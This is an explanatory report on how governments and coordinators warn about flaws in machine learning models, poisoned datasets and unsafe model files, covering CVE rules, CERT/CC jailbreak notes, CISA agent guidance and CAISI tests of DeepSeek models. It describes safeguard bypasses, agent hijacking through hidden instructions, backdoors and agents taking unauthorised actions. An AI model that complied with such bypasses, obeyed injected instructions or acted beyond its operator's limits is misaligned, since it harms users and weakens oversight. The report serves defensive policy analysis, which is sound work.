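# Government warnings about vulnerable machine learning models, poisoned datasets and unsafe model files

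## What does a security advisory do, and what would one about machine learning cover?

A security advisory is a public notice that describes a flaw in a product, what it affects and what users should do about it. Software companies publish advisories about their own products. Governments publish them too, mostly through security agencies, and sometimes order their own departments to act on them. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated in its 2022 brief *Securing AI* that these practices had developed over about forty years. It is a much newer question whether governments should publish such advisories about trained machine learning models, the datasets used to train them and the files that store them.

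Programmers write ordinary software line by line, and a flaw is usually in a line that someone can find and change. A model's behaviour comes instead from its weights, the numbers it learned in training, which can run into the billions. According to CSET's brief, flaws in models are therefore often harder to pin down than software flaws, though they can be easy to exploit.

### One software flaw, from report to warning

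React is a free code library that many websites use. In late 2025 it contained a flaw that let a stranger with no account or password run code on a website's server by sending it a crafted request. React's advisory (2025) came with a dated timeline, so the case is easy to follow.

Lachlan Davidson found the flaw and reported it privately on 29 November to Meta, the company behind React, through its bug bounty, a scheme that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. The next day Meta's security researchers confirmed the flaw and started on a fix with the React team. By 1 December the team had the fix and was working with hosting companies and other affected open source projects to test it and put temporary protections in place. On 3 December, only four days after the report, which is quick, the team released corrected versions and announced the flaw publicly. The practice of telling the supplier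 first and publishing on an agreed schedule is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD).

The advisory lists the affected and corrected versions, gives the upgrade commands, and states that sites running no React code on a server are not affected. The flaw has a severity score of 10.0, the maximum. React also told users not to rely on hosting companies' temporary protections, and withheld further technical detail until the fix had spread.

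That caution about temporary protections reflects the distinction security teams make between a fix and a mitigation. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, define a fix as a step that removes the vulnerable code or retires the whole system. A mitigation, such as filtering the traffic that reaches a server, reduces the harm but leaves the flaw in place. React users had a fix, but for many model flaws users may get only mitigations.

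The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program gives each publicly known flaw a unique number, its CVE ID, so that everyone can refer to it by the same name. This flaw became CVE-2025-55182. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) are organisations authorised to assign these numbers within a stated scope. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a CNA can be a software supplier, an open source project, a coordination centre, a bug bounty service or a research group. Meta is a CNA. According to a copy of the record at GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, Meta reserved the number in August, assigned it on 2 December and published it with the advisory a day later. Next.js, a popular framework built on React, briefly had a second number for the same flaw, but the root cause was identical, so one number had to cover both (Rapid7, 2025).

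The flaw appeared the same day in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs. The NVD takes in CVE records and adds details such as severity scores and product names. Meta's record names three React packages, and the NVD entry adds a long list of Next.js versions. A company that knows it runs Next.js but has never heard of the packages underneath can find its version in that list.

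Attackers also moved fast, and on 5 December the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, a list of flaws that attackers are known to be using. CISA adds a flaw only if it has a CVE ID, there is reliable evidence of real attacks, and users have a clear action to take. A failed attack counts as evidence, even one on a decoy machine, but a researcher's demonstration does not. According to the tracker in 0dayNews' *CISA KEV remediation deadlines*, the catalog held 1,814 flaws with deadlines by early December 2026.

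Those deadlines bind civilian agencies of the US federal government, which had a week to patch the React flaw. In June 2026 CISA issued a new directive that requires agencies to rank their patching by whether the machine is exposed, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalog, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control they gain (CISA, 2026). Agencies will have three days to fix a flaw that rates worst on all four criteria, and they must adopt this timetable by 7 December 2026. CISA's entries in the React record (active attacks, automatable, total control) suggest that any unpatched React server facing the internet would now fall under the three-day rule. The law firm Wiley Rein called the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). As the firm pointed out, the guidance does not deal with flaws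 that have no patch, and this gap would matter more for models than it does for websites.

### Who does what

The finder and the supplier did most of the work on React. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University is often involved in such cases but does not appear in the public record of this one. It is a coordinator, which connects the finder of a flaw with everyone who must act on it. Nobody needed a coordinator here because Meta had a channel for reports, the right to assign its own CVE IDs and engineers who could contact the hosting companies directly. A finder may need one when emails to the supplier go unanswered or when the flaw affects the products of many companies. CERT/CC is also a CNA and publishes its own Vulnerability Notes. Spring and colleagues, who worked at the institute that houses CERT/CC, mention that some of these notes describe flaws outside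 the scope of the CVE program. A government-supported channel therefore already exists for warnings without a CVE ID.

MITRE, a non-profit organisation, runs the CVE program and posts the records, and CISA pays for it. Their contract nearly ran out in 2025, causing about a day of panic among security professionals. Brumfield (2026) reported in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* that the two have since renegotiated it to remove the risk of a sudden loss of funding. NIST runs the NVD and writes security standards. Only CISA, of these bodies, gives orders, and only to federal civilian agencies. Everyone else is free to ignore an advisory, and many do.

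A flaw without a CVE ID tends to be overlooked. Spring and colleagues observed in 2020 that when US government rules call for patching all "known" vulnerabilities, people usually read "known" as "in the NVD", which accepts only flaws with a CVE ID. Commercial scanning tools work in much the same way. The dispute over whether a flaw in a trained model can have a CVE ID therefore affects whether such flaws are likely to be noticed.

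This system is also short of capacity, so warnings about models would add to a backlog. It produced about 140,000 CVE entries from 1999 to August 2020. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that the count for 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November. NIST (2026) added details to nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still could not clear its backlog. Since 15 April 2026 it has listed every flaw but given prompt attention only to those in the KEV catalog, in software the federal government uses, or in software that a 2021 executive order classes as critical, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*. Users can request details on other flaws by email. CISA has also cut back, and ended its weekly vulnerability bulletin on 28 September, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability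 Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot*.

### How a model is made and passed on

A developer starts by collecting data. For a language model, this is largely text from the web, far more than anyone could read. In training, a program repeatedly adjusts the model's weights until its outputs fit the data well. The developer may then train the model further, for example to refuse certain requests, before saving the weights in a model file.

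Some developers then keep the model file on their own servers and let customers send inputs over the internet. Others publish it, usually through an online repository, as an open-weight model that anyone can download, copy and alter. People who download one often fine-tune it, which means training it a little more on a smaller dataset for a particular job. They may also merge it with another model or compress it to run on cheaper hardware. Each of these changes produces a derivative model, which its maker can publish under any name. Finally, somebody serves the model, which means loading the file onto a machine where it answers users or controls a device.

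React's users could look to one supplier. But a model in use may have a dataset curator, an original developer, a repository, a fine-tuner and an operator, and these may be five organisations that have never been in contact with each other.

### What a warning could be about

Existing arrangements can handle bugs in the software that runs models. Spring and colleagues cite a flaw in TensorFlow, a widely used machine learning library, that received a CVE ID through the usual process. Problems in the weights, the data and the model files are harder to handle.

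A model can be vulnerable even if nobody has tampered with it. An adversarial input is one crafted to make a normally working model err. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on these systems, gives the well-known example of altered stop signs that image models classified as speed limit signs. The attacker needs no access to the model's file or its training data, only the chance to put something in front of the camera. The weakness arises during training, so the developer is the one who could reduce it, but CSET's brief warns that patches of this kind are often only partial fixes and can cost money or reduce accuracy. The car's operator can add mitigations, such as a second sensor. The weakness would also be hard to list in the KEV catalog, because CISA defines exploitation as running malicious code on somebody's system without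 permission, and an altered road sign runs no code.

A safeguard bypass is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a chatbot might refuse to write malicious software until a user finds a phrasing that makes it comply every time. If the chatbot runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can block that phrasing and retrain the model, and every user gets the change. With an open-weight model, the developer can publish a better version, but the copies on other people's machines stay the same.

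Data poisoning happens earlier, when someone plants or alters training data so that models trained on it misbehave. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2024) warned in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the previous edition of the NIST catalogue, that developers who gather their data from the web are exposed to poisoning on a large scale. If an attacker fills public web pages with example programs that all contain the same security hole, and a popular dataset collects them, coding assistants trained on that dataset could suggest code with the same hole to their users. The dataset's curator can delete the pages in an afternoon, but that doesn't fix models that have already learned from them. Each model's developers would have to retrain it or find some way to compensate, and they may not have told anyone which data they used.

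Poisoning can also produce a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A face recognition model on a laboratory door might work correctly for every member of staff but also admit anyone wearing glasses with a certain pattern. Ordinary testing would probably miss this, since testers have no reason to try the glasses. An attacker can get the same result by tampering with the weights of a finished model. The 2024 edition of the NIST catalogue describes this danger in pre-trained models that other organisations use directly or fine-tune. On the attacker's signal, such a model might stop working, give wrong results or leak data. A fine-tuned model may inherit the backdoor from the original. The developer can withdraw the original, but each organisation that fine-tuned it has to learn of the problem, then check its own version or start again from a clean model.

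An unsafe model file can harm users even if the weights inside it are good. Some file formats can carry executable code along with the numbers, and that code runs when somebody loads the file. A student who downloads a free translation model could have her passwords stolen as soon as she loads it. The React flaw is similar. Its record classifies it as deserialization of untrusted data, meaning that a program rebuilds working objects from data it received without checking what they will do. The 2024 NIST catalogue lists deserialization among the supply chain attacks on generative AI. As with ordinary software, the repository can take the file down, and users can delete it or switch to a format that holds only numbers. An ordinary advisory would need less change to cover unsafe model files than any of the other cases here.

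For the others, even listing the affected products is difficult. React's team could list version numbers, but according to CSET's brief, models are often tailored to each user, so a flaw may exist in one user's copy and not in another's even if both began with the same base model.

Should governments warn the public about such flaws at all, given that attackers will read the warning too? What legal authority would allow an agency to name a particular company's model, dataset or file? How would a report get from the person who found the problem to the people who need to act on it?

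## What have governments and their coordinators published so far?

The US government funds public warnings about flaws in models. CERT/CC writes them in the same series of Vulnerability Notes it uses for ordinary software, and its 2025 notes on chatbots end with "Sponsored by CISA". Much of the other published material is general advice or covers the software around a model. The main exception is a series of government test reports on Chinese models.

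### Vulnerability notes about models

On 19 March 2020, CERT/CC published note VU#425163 about adversarial inputs to classifiers, which are models that sort inputs under labels such as "stop sign" or "speed limit sign". The note applies to any neural network classifier trained by gradient descent, the usual method, which adjusts the weights in whatever direction reduces the error. The note attributes the problem to this training method.

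They could publish it because CERT/CC defines a vulnerability broadly enough that it need not involve faulty code. The definition that Spring and colleagues quote covers roughly any set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one.

The note also defines the flaw formally. Write x for an input (the pixel values of a photo, say), y for its label, and f(θ, x) for the output of a network with weights θ. A loss function L measures how wrong each output is, and training aims for the weights with the lowest expected loss:

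θ* = arg min over θ of E[ L( f(θ, x), y ) ]

Here E is the average over inputs and their labels. Finding θ* exactly would usually take far too much computing, so gradient descent finds a good enough approximation, θ̂. The vulnerability is that an attacker can take the trained network and find a second input x′, within a small distance ε of x, that the network labels as y′, a label the attacker chose, instead of y. CERT/CC calls ε "arbitrary", which is a little too strong, since a network whose outputs vary smoothly won't relabel an ordinary input if the change is small enough. But ε can be so small that a person can't tell the two pictures apart.

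In the cases CERT/CC knew of, an attack took between seconds and weeks of computing on ordinary machines. Attacks were easier when the attacker knew more about the training data or the model. An attacker could make a speech recogniser transcribe an audio clip as any text they chose, or fool a face recognition system with a pair of eyeglass frames. In March 2019 researchers on a closed road course used stickers on the road surface to make a Tesla on autopilot change lanes. By January 2020 others had shown similar attacks with projected images.

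CERT/CC knew of no specific practical fix. It recommended adversarial training, in which developers add doctored inputs to the training data, and testing against known attacks. This makes attacks much harder but does not guarantee protection. It also recommended defence in depth, which means surrounding the model with other protections, as with any software. CERT/CC warned that two other proposed remedies, cleaning up the inputs beforehand and hiding the gradient (the information that guides an attacker's search), do not work against an attacker who expects them.

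The note is unusual for an advisory. CERT/CC notified no companies because the information was generic, and the severity score contains only blank fields and zeros. A hospital buying a diagnostic tool couldn't use the note to check whether the tool was affected, because companies tend not to disclose which algorithms they use. It would have been safest to assume that it was. Engineers could at least act on the training advice. CERT/CC last revised the note in June 2020, but the warning remains relevant, since NIST's 2025 catalogue of attacks still described the same weakness.

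Two notes from 2025 do name products, and both concern jailbreaks, which bypass a model's safeguards. CERT/CC published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) on 30 January, 45 days after notifying OpenAI. Dave Kuszmar had found a way around ChatGPT's refusals that could get it to explain, for example, how to make weapons or drugs. CERT/CC reproduced the bypass several times. ChatGPT removed the request with a message that it violated usage policies, then answered it anyway, so a filter evidently detected the request but didn't block the answer.

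OpenAI had mitigated the flaw by the time the note appeared, which suggests that the private report prompted the change and that the note mainly served to inform outsiders. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers, so users had nothing to install, and the note contains no instructions for them. It does outline the method, including which variants worked best in testing. Publishing those details seems easier to justify for a hosted service that has already been changed than for a model that people run on their own machines.

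Kuszmar also reported one of the two bypasses in CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), published on 25 April, and Jacob Liddle reported the other. Kuszmar's bypass worked on ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral AI. Liddle's worked on all of these except Meta AI. Almost identical wording worked on all the affected services, which CERT/CC took as a sign that many popular systems share a weakness. It considered each bypass to be of low severity alone but thought the breadth of the problem raised the risk.

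Coordination was much messier than for React because so many companies were involved. CERT/CC notified five of them on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X, the company behind Grok, only on 8 April, 17 days before publication. Microsoft, which makes Copilot, isn't on the list of notified companies. According to the note's summary, "various affected vendors" provided statements and changed their services, but the list below it contains a statement only from DeepSeek and gives the status of the other six as unknown.

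DeepSeek disputed the classification. The reporter's example apparently showed the model revealing its internal settings, and DeepSeek replied that the model had made them up. It therefore regarded the finding as a traditional bypass rather than a vulnerability in the system's architecture, but it didn't deny that the bypass worked. CERT/CC recorded DeepSeek as "not affected" by Kuszmar's bypass while still naming it among the affected services. The disagreement over what counts as a vulnerability also matters for whether such flaws can have CVE IDs, and neither of the 2025 notes lists one.

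In the machine-readable copy of its April note, CERT/CC gives the issuing authority as "CERT/CC under DHS/CISA" (CISA is part of the Department of Homeland Security, or DHS). The note is about the closest thing in the record to a US government advisory on named AI products. But it names services, so a company running its own copy of DeepSeek from downloaded weights couldn't tell from the note whether that copy was affected.

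### Guidance that names no product

Security agencies have also published a lot of general guidance on AI. In November 2023, CISA (2023) and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre released joint guidelines for building AI systems securely. The guidelines are mainly for companies that provide AI systems, and they cover the design, development, deployment and operation of every kind of AI system. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) and partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released guidance on adopting AI agents, which are systems that take actions on a user's behalf. Eddy (2026) reported in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* on 3 December that CISA had followed this with advice on containing intrusions that involve AI agents, after seeing such intrusions across government and critical infrastructure.

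Advice like this can improve how developers work, but nobody can learn from it about a problem in a model they already run. An organisation might follow all of it and still load a model that somebody tampered with last month.

The October 2026 guidance comes closer to addressing disclosure. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA, the US signals intelligence service), is for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. NIST's part came from its AI centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The agencies accordingly use the term "super intelligence agents", but they define such an agent as at least one generative model plus software that gives it tools and lets it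 act, which would fit most current AI agents.

The document sets out ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that breach the limits its operator set. Examples include making an unauthorised payment or breaking into another company's system. Developers should limit what agents can access, watch for unexpected activity and build ways to stop an agent quickly. They should also open a channel for outsiders to report incidents. That could give a finder somewhere to send a report, as Meta's bug bounty did for React. The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

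In a footnote, however, NIST, NSA and CISA count an agent's actions as instructed if they were caused by an attacker's prompt or by a backdoor that somebody deliberately planted in its model. They therefore don't treat either one as the primary cause of a control incident. This is logical, since a person did direct the agent, and the agencies wanted a category for agents that go wrong by themselves. If a laboratory found that an agent had copied files to a stranger because of a backdoor in its open-weight model, it could handle the theft as an ordinary cybersecurity incident. But other users of the model would need a warning, and the definition of a control incident doesn't lead to one.

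### AI software in the KEV catalog

CISA's catalog of exploited flaws gives the clearest evidence that attackers target AI systems in practice. On 5 May 2025 CISA added a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-3248*, Langflow failed to check who was using one of its functions, and federal agencies had until 26 May to apply the supplier's mitigations or, if there were none, stop using Langflow. CISA also warned that the flaw affected a common open source component that other products might contain.

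An order to stop using a product would suit a model that nobody can repair. An agency could follow it without understanding how the model works, as long as it knew where the model was running.

CISA listed Langflow again in August 2026, for a flaw in versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 that let strangers run code on the server, according to *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026) from ThaiCERT, Thailand's national response team. It has listed LiteLLM more often. LiteLLM is a valuable target because it is a gateway that connects a company's programs to many different language models. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM*, reported a May entry for a flaw that attackers had begun exploiting at the end of April. CISA added a LiteLLM command injection flaw in June, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds BerriAI LiteLLM and Check Point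 Security Gateway Vulnerabilities*.

On 2 September CISA added seven more exploited flaws to the catalog. They included one in LiteLLM and others in Kestra, a workflow tool, and Starlette, a library for building web services, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). The LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-59822, let somebody without a valid key reach the tools connected to the gateway. It had been in the US database since 8 July, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026), eight weeks before CISA added it to the KEV catalog. Federal agencies had until 16 September to install version 1.84.0, which fixed it.

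CISA put the flaw in the catalog on evidence of real attacks, information that a forecast would have missed. EPSS, a widely used score, estimates how likely attackers are to use a flaw in the next 30 days. In late November, with the flaw already in the catalog, its score was only 0.8%, according to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026).

The warning also spread abroad under its CVE number. *CVE-2026-59822* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives the flaw's severity score, the affected versions and the fix. ThaiCERT relayed the earlier entries to readers in Thailand.

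All these flaws are in ordinary software, so a company could replace every model behind its LiteLLM gateway and still have the LiteLLM flaw. Updating LiteLLM, in turn, wouldn't remove a backdoor from a model. The entries therefore don't show whether the system could handle flaws in weights or data.

### Government tests of named models

CAISI has named particular models and measured how they behave under attack. In September 2025 it evaluated three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. NIST reported in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. It warned that their security shortcomings and censorship might put application developers, consumers and US national security at risk.

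The testers compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with American models from OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss) and Anthropic (Opus 4). According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, they used 19 benchmarks and ran weights on their own machines instead of using the developers' services. This presumably applies only to the open-weight models, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of GPT-5 or Opus 4.

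In one set of tests, CAISI combined harmful requests with publicly known safeguard bypasses and counted how often each model complied. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports that the most resistant DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. TechRepublic gives figures that don't quite match, 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for the American models, but the gap is more than 80 percentage points in both accounts.

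CAISI also tested agent hijacking, which is an attack on the user, unlike a safeguard bypass, which the user carries out. CAISI explains that the attacker hides instructions in an email, website or code repository that the agent will read, and the agent may then leak the user's data or run malicious code. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow such instructions. In simulations they sent phishing messages, ran malware and stole data. BABL AI gives only the ratio, so it's hard to tell how often an attack on either group would succeed.

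These results are more useful than CERT/CC's notes for somebody choosing a model. They apply to exact versions, and because CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself, they apply to downloaded copies too. A company that adds its own filters might get better results than the weights alone. The comparison with GPT-5 and Opus 4 is less direct because hosted services can have protections outside the model, so the open-weight gpt-oss is the fairest comparison. Users have no corrected version to install when a model complies 94% of the time, but they can choose another model, add filters or keep the model away from sensitive data.

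The evaluation covers a lot that wouldn't belong in an advisory. CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model at similar performance, and that DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. It produced the report under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which requires federal evaluation of foreign AI systems, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. A reader could reasonably wonder whether the aim was to protect users or to promote American products. The security figures may be sound, but including price comparisons in the same document makes the warning harder to trust.

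Later evaluations also covered Chinese models, and several of their main findings concern capability. CAISI found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it was released in November 2025. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the best American ones (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*).

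The assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, has more about security. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and described its safeguards and security as mixed. The safeguards let the model help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models. But GLM-5.2 seemed potentially harder to hijack or bypass than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. This result is some evidence against the suspicion that CAISI only looks for faults in Chinese products. It isn't clear whether the DeepSeek report influenced Z.ai. NIST has since added a page on GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, which was released on 14 August.

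Two other official notices involving DeepSeek are easy to confuse with these evaluations. The Czech Republic has issued a formal warning about DeepSeek's products. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of "industrial-scale" distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs), according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026). That advisory concerned the companies' conduct and reported no flaw in a model.

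### Poisoned datasets and backdoored models

None of the notices described here names a poisoned dataset, a backdoored model or an unsafe model file, though an agency may have published one that does. The format of the notices doesn't seem to prevent it. In 2020, CERT/CC published a note with no supplier, no severity score and no complete fix, and it could presumably do the same for a dataset.

Getting evidence is a bigger problem. CAISI can measure safeguard bypasses by sending a model known prompts and reading the answers. This method won't reveal a backdoor unless one of the prompts contains the trigger, and poisoned data may be just as hard to detect from outside. An agency would need another way to find these flaws, or a finder who brought it proof.

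The table covers only the notices described above.

| Kind of notice | Model | Dataset | Model file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability notes | One on a whole class of classifiers, two on named chatbots | None | None |
| General guidance | Advice to developers and operators, no product named | General advice at most | General advice at most |
| KEV entries | None, only the software around models | None | None |
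| Evaluations | Named versions, with test results | None | None |

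## Can a flaw in a trained model be given a vulnerability number?

None of CERT/CC's three notes on models has a CVE ID, so most tools that scan for known flaws will miss the ones these notes describe. A scanner usually works out which version of a program a machine is running and looks it up in a list of flaws that have CVE IDs. In an example from Spring and colleagues, a scanner that finds version 2.2.31 of the Apache web server reports CVE-2017-9788, and the owner knows to install a later version. A hospital could scan every machine it owns, get a clean result and still rely on a diagnostic model with the weakness that CERT/CC described in 2020.

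A flaw in a trained model can get a vulnerability number, and at least one probably has. CVE-2019-8760 is a weakness in Face ID, the face recognition system on Apple's phones, and Apple fixed it by "improving Face ID machine learning models". Apple gave no further details. This case was easy because Apple owned the model and could update it. Assigning a number is much harder when nobody owns the weakness or nobody knows how to fix it.

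### Algorithms and trained models

In 2020, Spring and colleagues asked what would happen if machine learning flaws got CVE IDs. They considered assigning an ID either to the training algorithm, which is the mathematical procedure that produces a model from data, or to the trained model itself. For the algorithm, their example was CERT/CC's note on gradient descent. For the trained model, they used a T-shirt whose printed pattern hid its wearer from two popular person detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2, and named the imaginary entry "CVE-tee". They followed both examples through the six services that make up vulnerability management: discovery, report intake, analysis, coordination, disclosure and response.

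Discovery would change least, since researchers already find these flaws in large numbers. One tracker listed over 1,900 papers on adversarial attacks between 2014 and 2020. Counting the flaws is harder. The CVE program gives separate IDs to flaws that suppliers can fix independently, so a flaw in gradient descent would have one ID, which every model trained with it would inherit. If IDs went to trained models, every new model would come with an open CVE ID, because in 2020 all models were vulnerable to an attacker who knew their defences. Spring and colleagues thought this might be healthy, as a reminder to use models carefully where security matters, but an ID that applies to every model doesn't help a buyer choose between two products.

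At intake, analysts sort new reports and score their severity. CERT/CC had left the score on its gradient descent note blank, so Spring and colleagues tried to score the flaw with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scale from 0 to 10. Analysts rate how easy an attack is and how much damage it could do in a reasonable worst case. An attacker could plausibly force a misclassification over a network, by an automated method, with no account and no action by the user, so the flaw gets the worst rating on all four measures of ease. The damage can spread beyond the model, for example to the car it steers. The attack can cause a serious loss of integrity, because the label is wrong, and a serious loss of availability if the car crashes. The flaw scores 10.0, the same as the React flaw, even if the attack exposes no confidential data.

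Spring and colleagues doubted that this was reasonable and suspected that CVSS was at fault, since people complain similarly about using it for medical devices and robots. They also expected most trained models to score above 9.0. If nearly every model flaw is rated critical, the score can't help anyone decide what to deal with first. According to The Hacker News (2026), NIST's NVD also no longer routinely adds its own severity score when a CNA has already supplied one.

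There would be far more model flaws than algorithm flaws to process, because one algorithm can produce any number of models. Spring and colleagues still expected no more than several hundred model IDs a year, compared with about 20,000 CVE IDs of all kinds in 2019. That estimate looks low now that so many people publish derivative models.

During analysis, a security team looks for the root cause and checks whether it has the affected component anywhere. This check is often impossible for algorithms, and companies may claim that their choice of algorithm is a trade secret. A trained model is a more definite thing to look for, and it allows more specific advice. A site that uses one of the detectors in the T-shirt example could require staff to wear uniforms, or switch to infrared cameras and a model trained on infrared images. Clothing that shows a deceptive heat pattern is much harder to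 make than a printed T-shirt.

Coordination is difficult because no list exists of the products that use a particular algorithm, or a particular model and its derivatives, so it is unclear whom to notify. The finders might be puzzled too, since they would have known about the general problem for years. With trained models, there is also a risk that researchers might see a CVE ID as a black mark and stop sharing their work. Spring and colleagues were still fairly hopeful, because security teams had already built working relationships with medical device makers, with some help from regulators.

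Spring and colleagues were less sure about disclosure. Machine learning researchers tended to publish attacks without warning anyone, whereas most security researchers give the supplier time to prepare. Spring's team thought it almost certain that the two practices would conflict, but didn't try to predict the outcome. There has been at least some change since then, as CERT/CC gave OpenAI 45 days' notice before publishing its January 2025 note.

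A CVE ID is normally most useful when organisations respond to a vulnerability, but it might achieve little for a flaw in a trained model. Scanners can't recognise most algorithms or models inside a product, so for some years staff would have to record them by hand. The IDs might exist without anyone ever matching them to a real system. Or owners might learn exactly which of their systems are vulnerable but have no fix to install. They could still switch off a system if they decide it isn't worth the risk.

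Spring and colleagues made no firm recommendation, but on their evidence, trained models seem better suited to vulnerability numbers than algorithms do. A model has a version and may stay in use for years, and its owner can replace it.

### Who decides under the CVE rules

The CVE Program's current rules, the *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), took effect on 25 August 2026. They define a vulnerability in two parts. The first requires an exploitable weakness in a product, with a "negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". The second is CERT/CC's broader definition, based on violations of a security policy.

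The CNA whose scope fits best, usually the supplier, first decides whether to assign a number. If the flaw is already public and this CNA refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, the decision passes to a "root", an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs. If the root decides that the flaw is a vulnerability, it must direct another CNA to assign the number. If the flaw is still private and the supplier denies that it is a vulnerability, the finder has to go through a dispute process instead. This creates an awkward incentive to publish first, because doing so gets the finder an independent decision more directly.

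AI companies therefore decide first whether a flaw in their own models gets a CVE ID. OpenAI generally assigns IDs for flaws in software it distributes but not for problems on its servers, so most flaws in ChatGPT would go without one. The rules don't require this, and they provide a tag for records about products that exist only as hosted services. *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) reports that Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026, with a scope that covers its services as well as its software. A refusal isn't always final. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* describe a case in which one CNA initially saw no vulnerability and another published the record anyway.

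Several rules favour numbering model flaws. CNAs "MUST NOT consider the type of technology" as the sole basis for deciding whether to assign an ID, and the rules list machine learning as an example. They should assign an ID whether or not there is a fix. If they can't decide after a reasonable effort, they should "err on the side of assignment".

The CVE Program's rule on bypasses makes it harder to number many jailbreaks as vulnerabilities. Under its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), bypassing a detection system generally didn't count as a vulnerability unless the product explicitly claimed to detect a pattern and failed. The 2026 rule applies to bypasses of "inherently imperfect" techniques, except when the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability. A model's trained refusals seem inherently imperfect, so a new phrasing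 that gets past them probably wouldn't qualify. But in CERT/CC's January 2025 case, ChatGPT flagged a request as a violation and answered it anyway. That looks more like a faulty implementation, and a CNA could reasonably number it.

Spring and colleagues tested CERT/CC's gradient descent note against the 2020 rules and concluded that it deserved a CVE ID. They relied mainly on a rule, still in force, that requires the CNA to assign a single ID for a shared problem when there is no secure way to use the shared functionality. They knew of no secure way to train a model by gradient descent.

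Some of CERT/CC's own analysts disagreed. They argued that nobody owns gradient descent and that not every model is exposed to inputs that an attacker controls. Many organisations also require their staff to fix anything with a CVE ID promptly, and a prompt fix would be impossible for this flaw. The analysts preferred an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of types of weakness. For example, the CWE has an entry for buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, while a CVE ID is given to a buffer overflow in one particular browser.

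By 2020 the CWE list had an entry for adversarial inputs, CWE-1039, which covers recognition systems that fail to detect or handle doctored inputs. Microsoft and Harvard researchers had listed 11 ways attackers could make machine learning fail, so Spring and colleagues thought at least ten more entries were needed. According to Cisco, a CWE working group with members from industry and government has since started adding AI entries. Developers can use these entries to avoid weaknesses while designing a product, but owners can't use them to find out whether a product already in service is affected.

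### The dispute over models

NVIDIA makes AI chips and also releases models, so it has a stake in the answer. NVIDIA, in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, argues that weights are static numbers and that the exploitable weaknesses are in the software that loads and exposes them. It proposes two tests for any request to number a model:

1. Has the model failed at its intended job of turning inputs into outputs, in a way that violates a security property?
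2. Is the problem unique to this model, so that a CVE ID would help users find and fix it?

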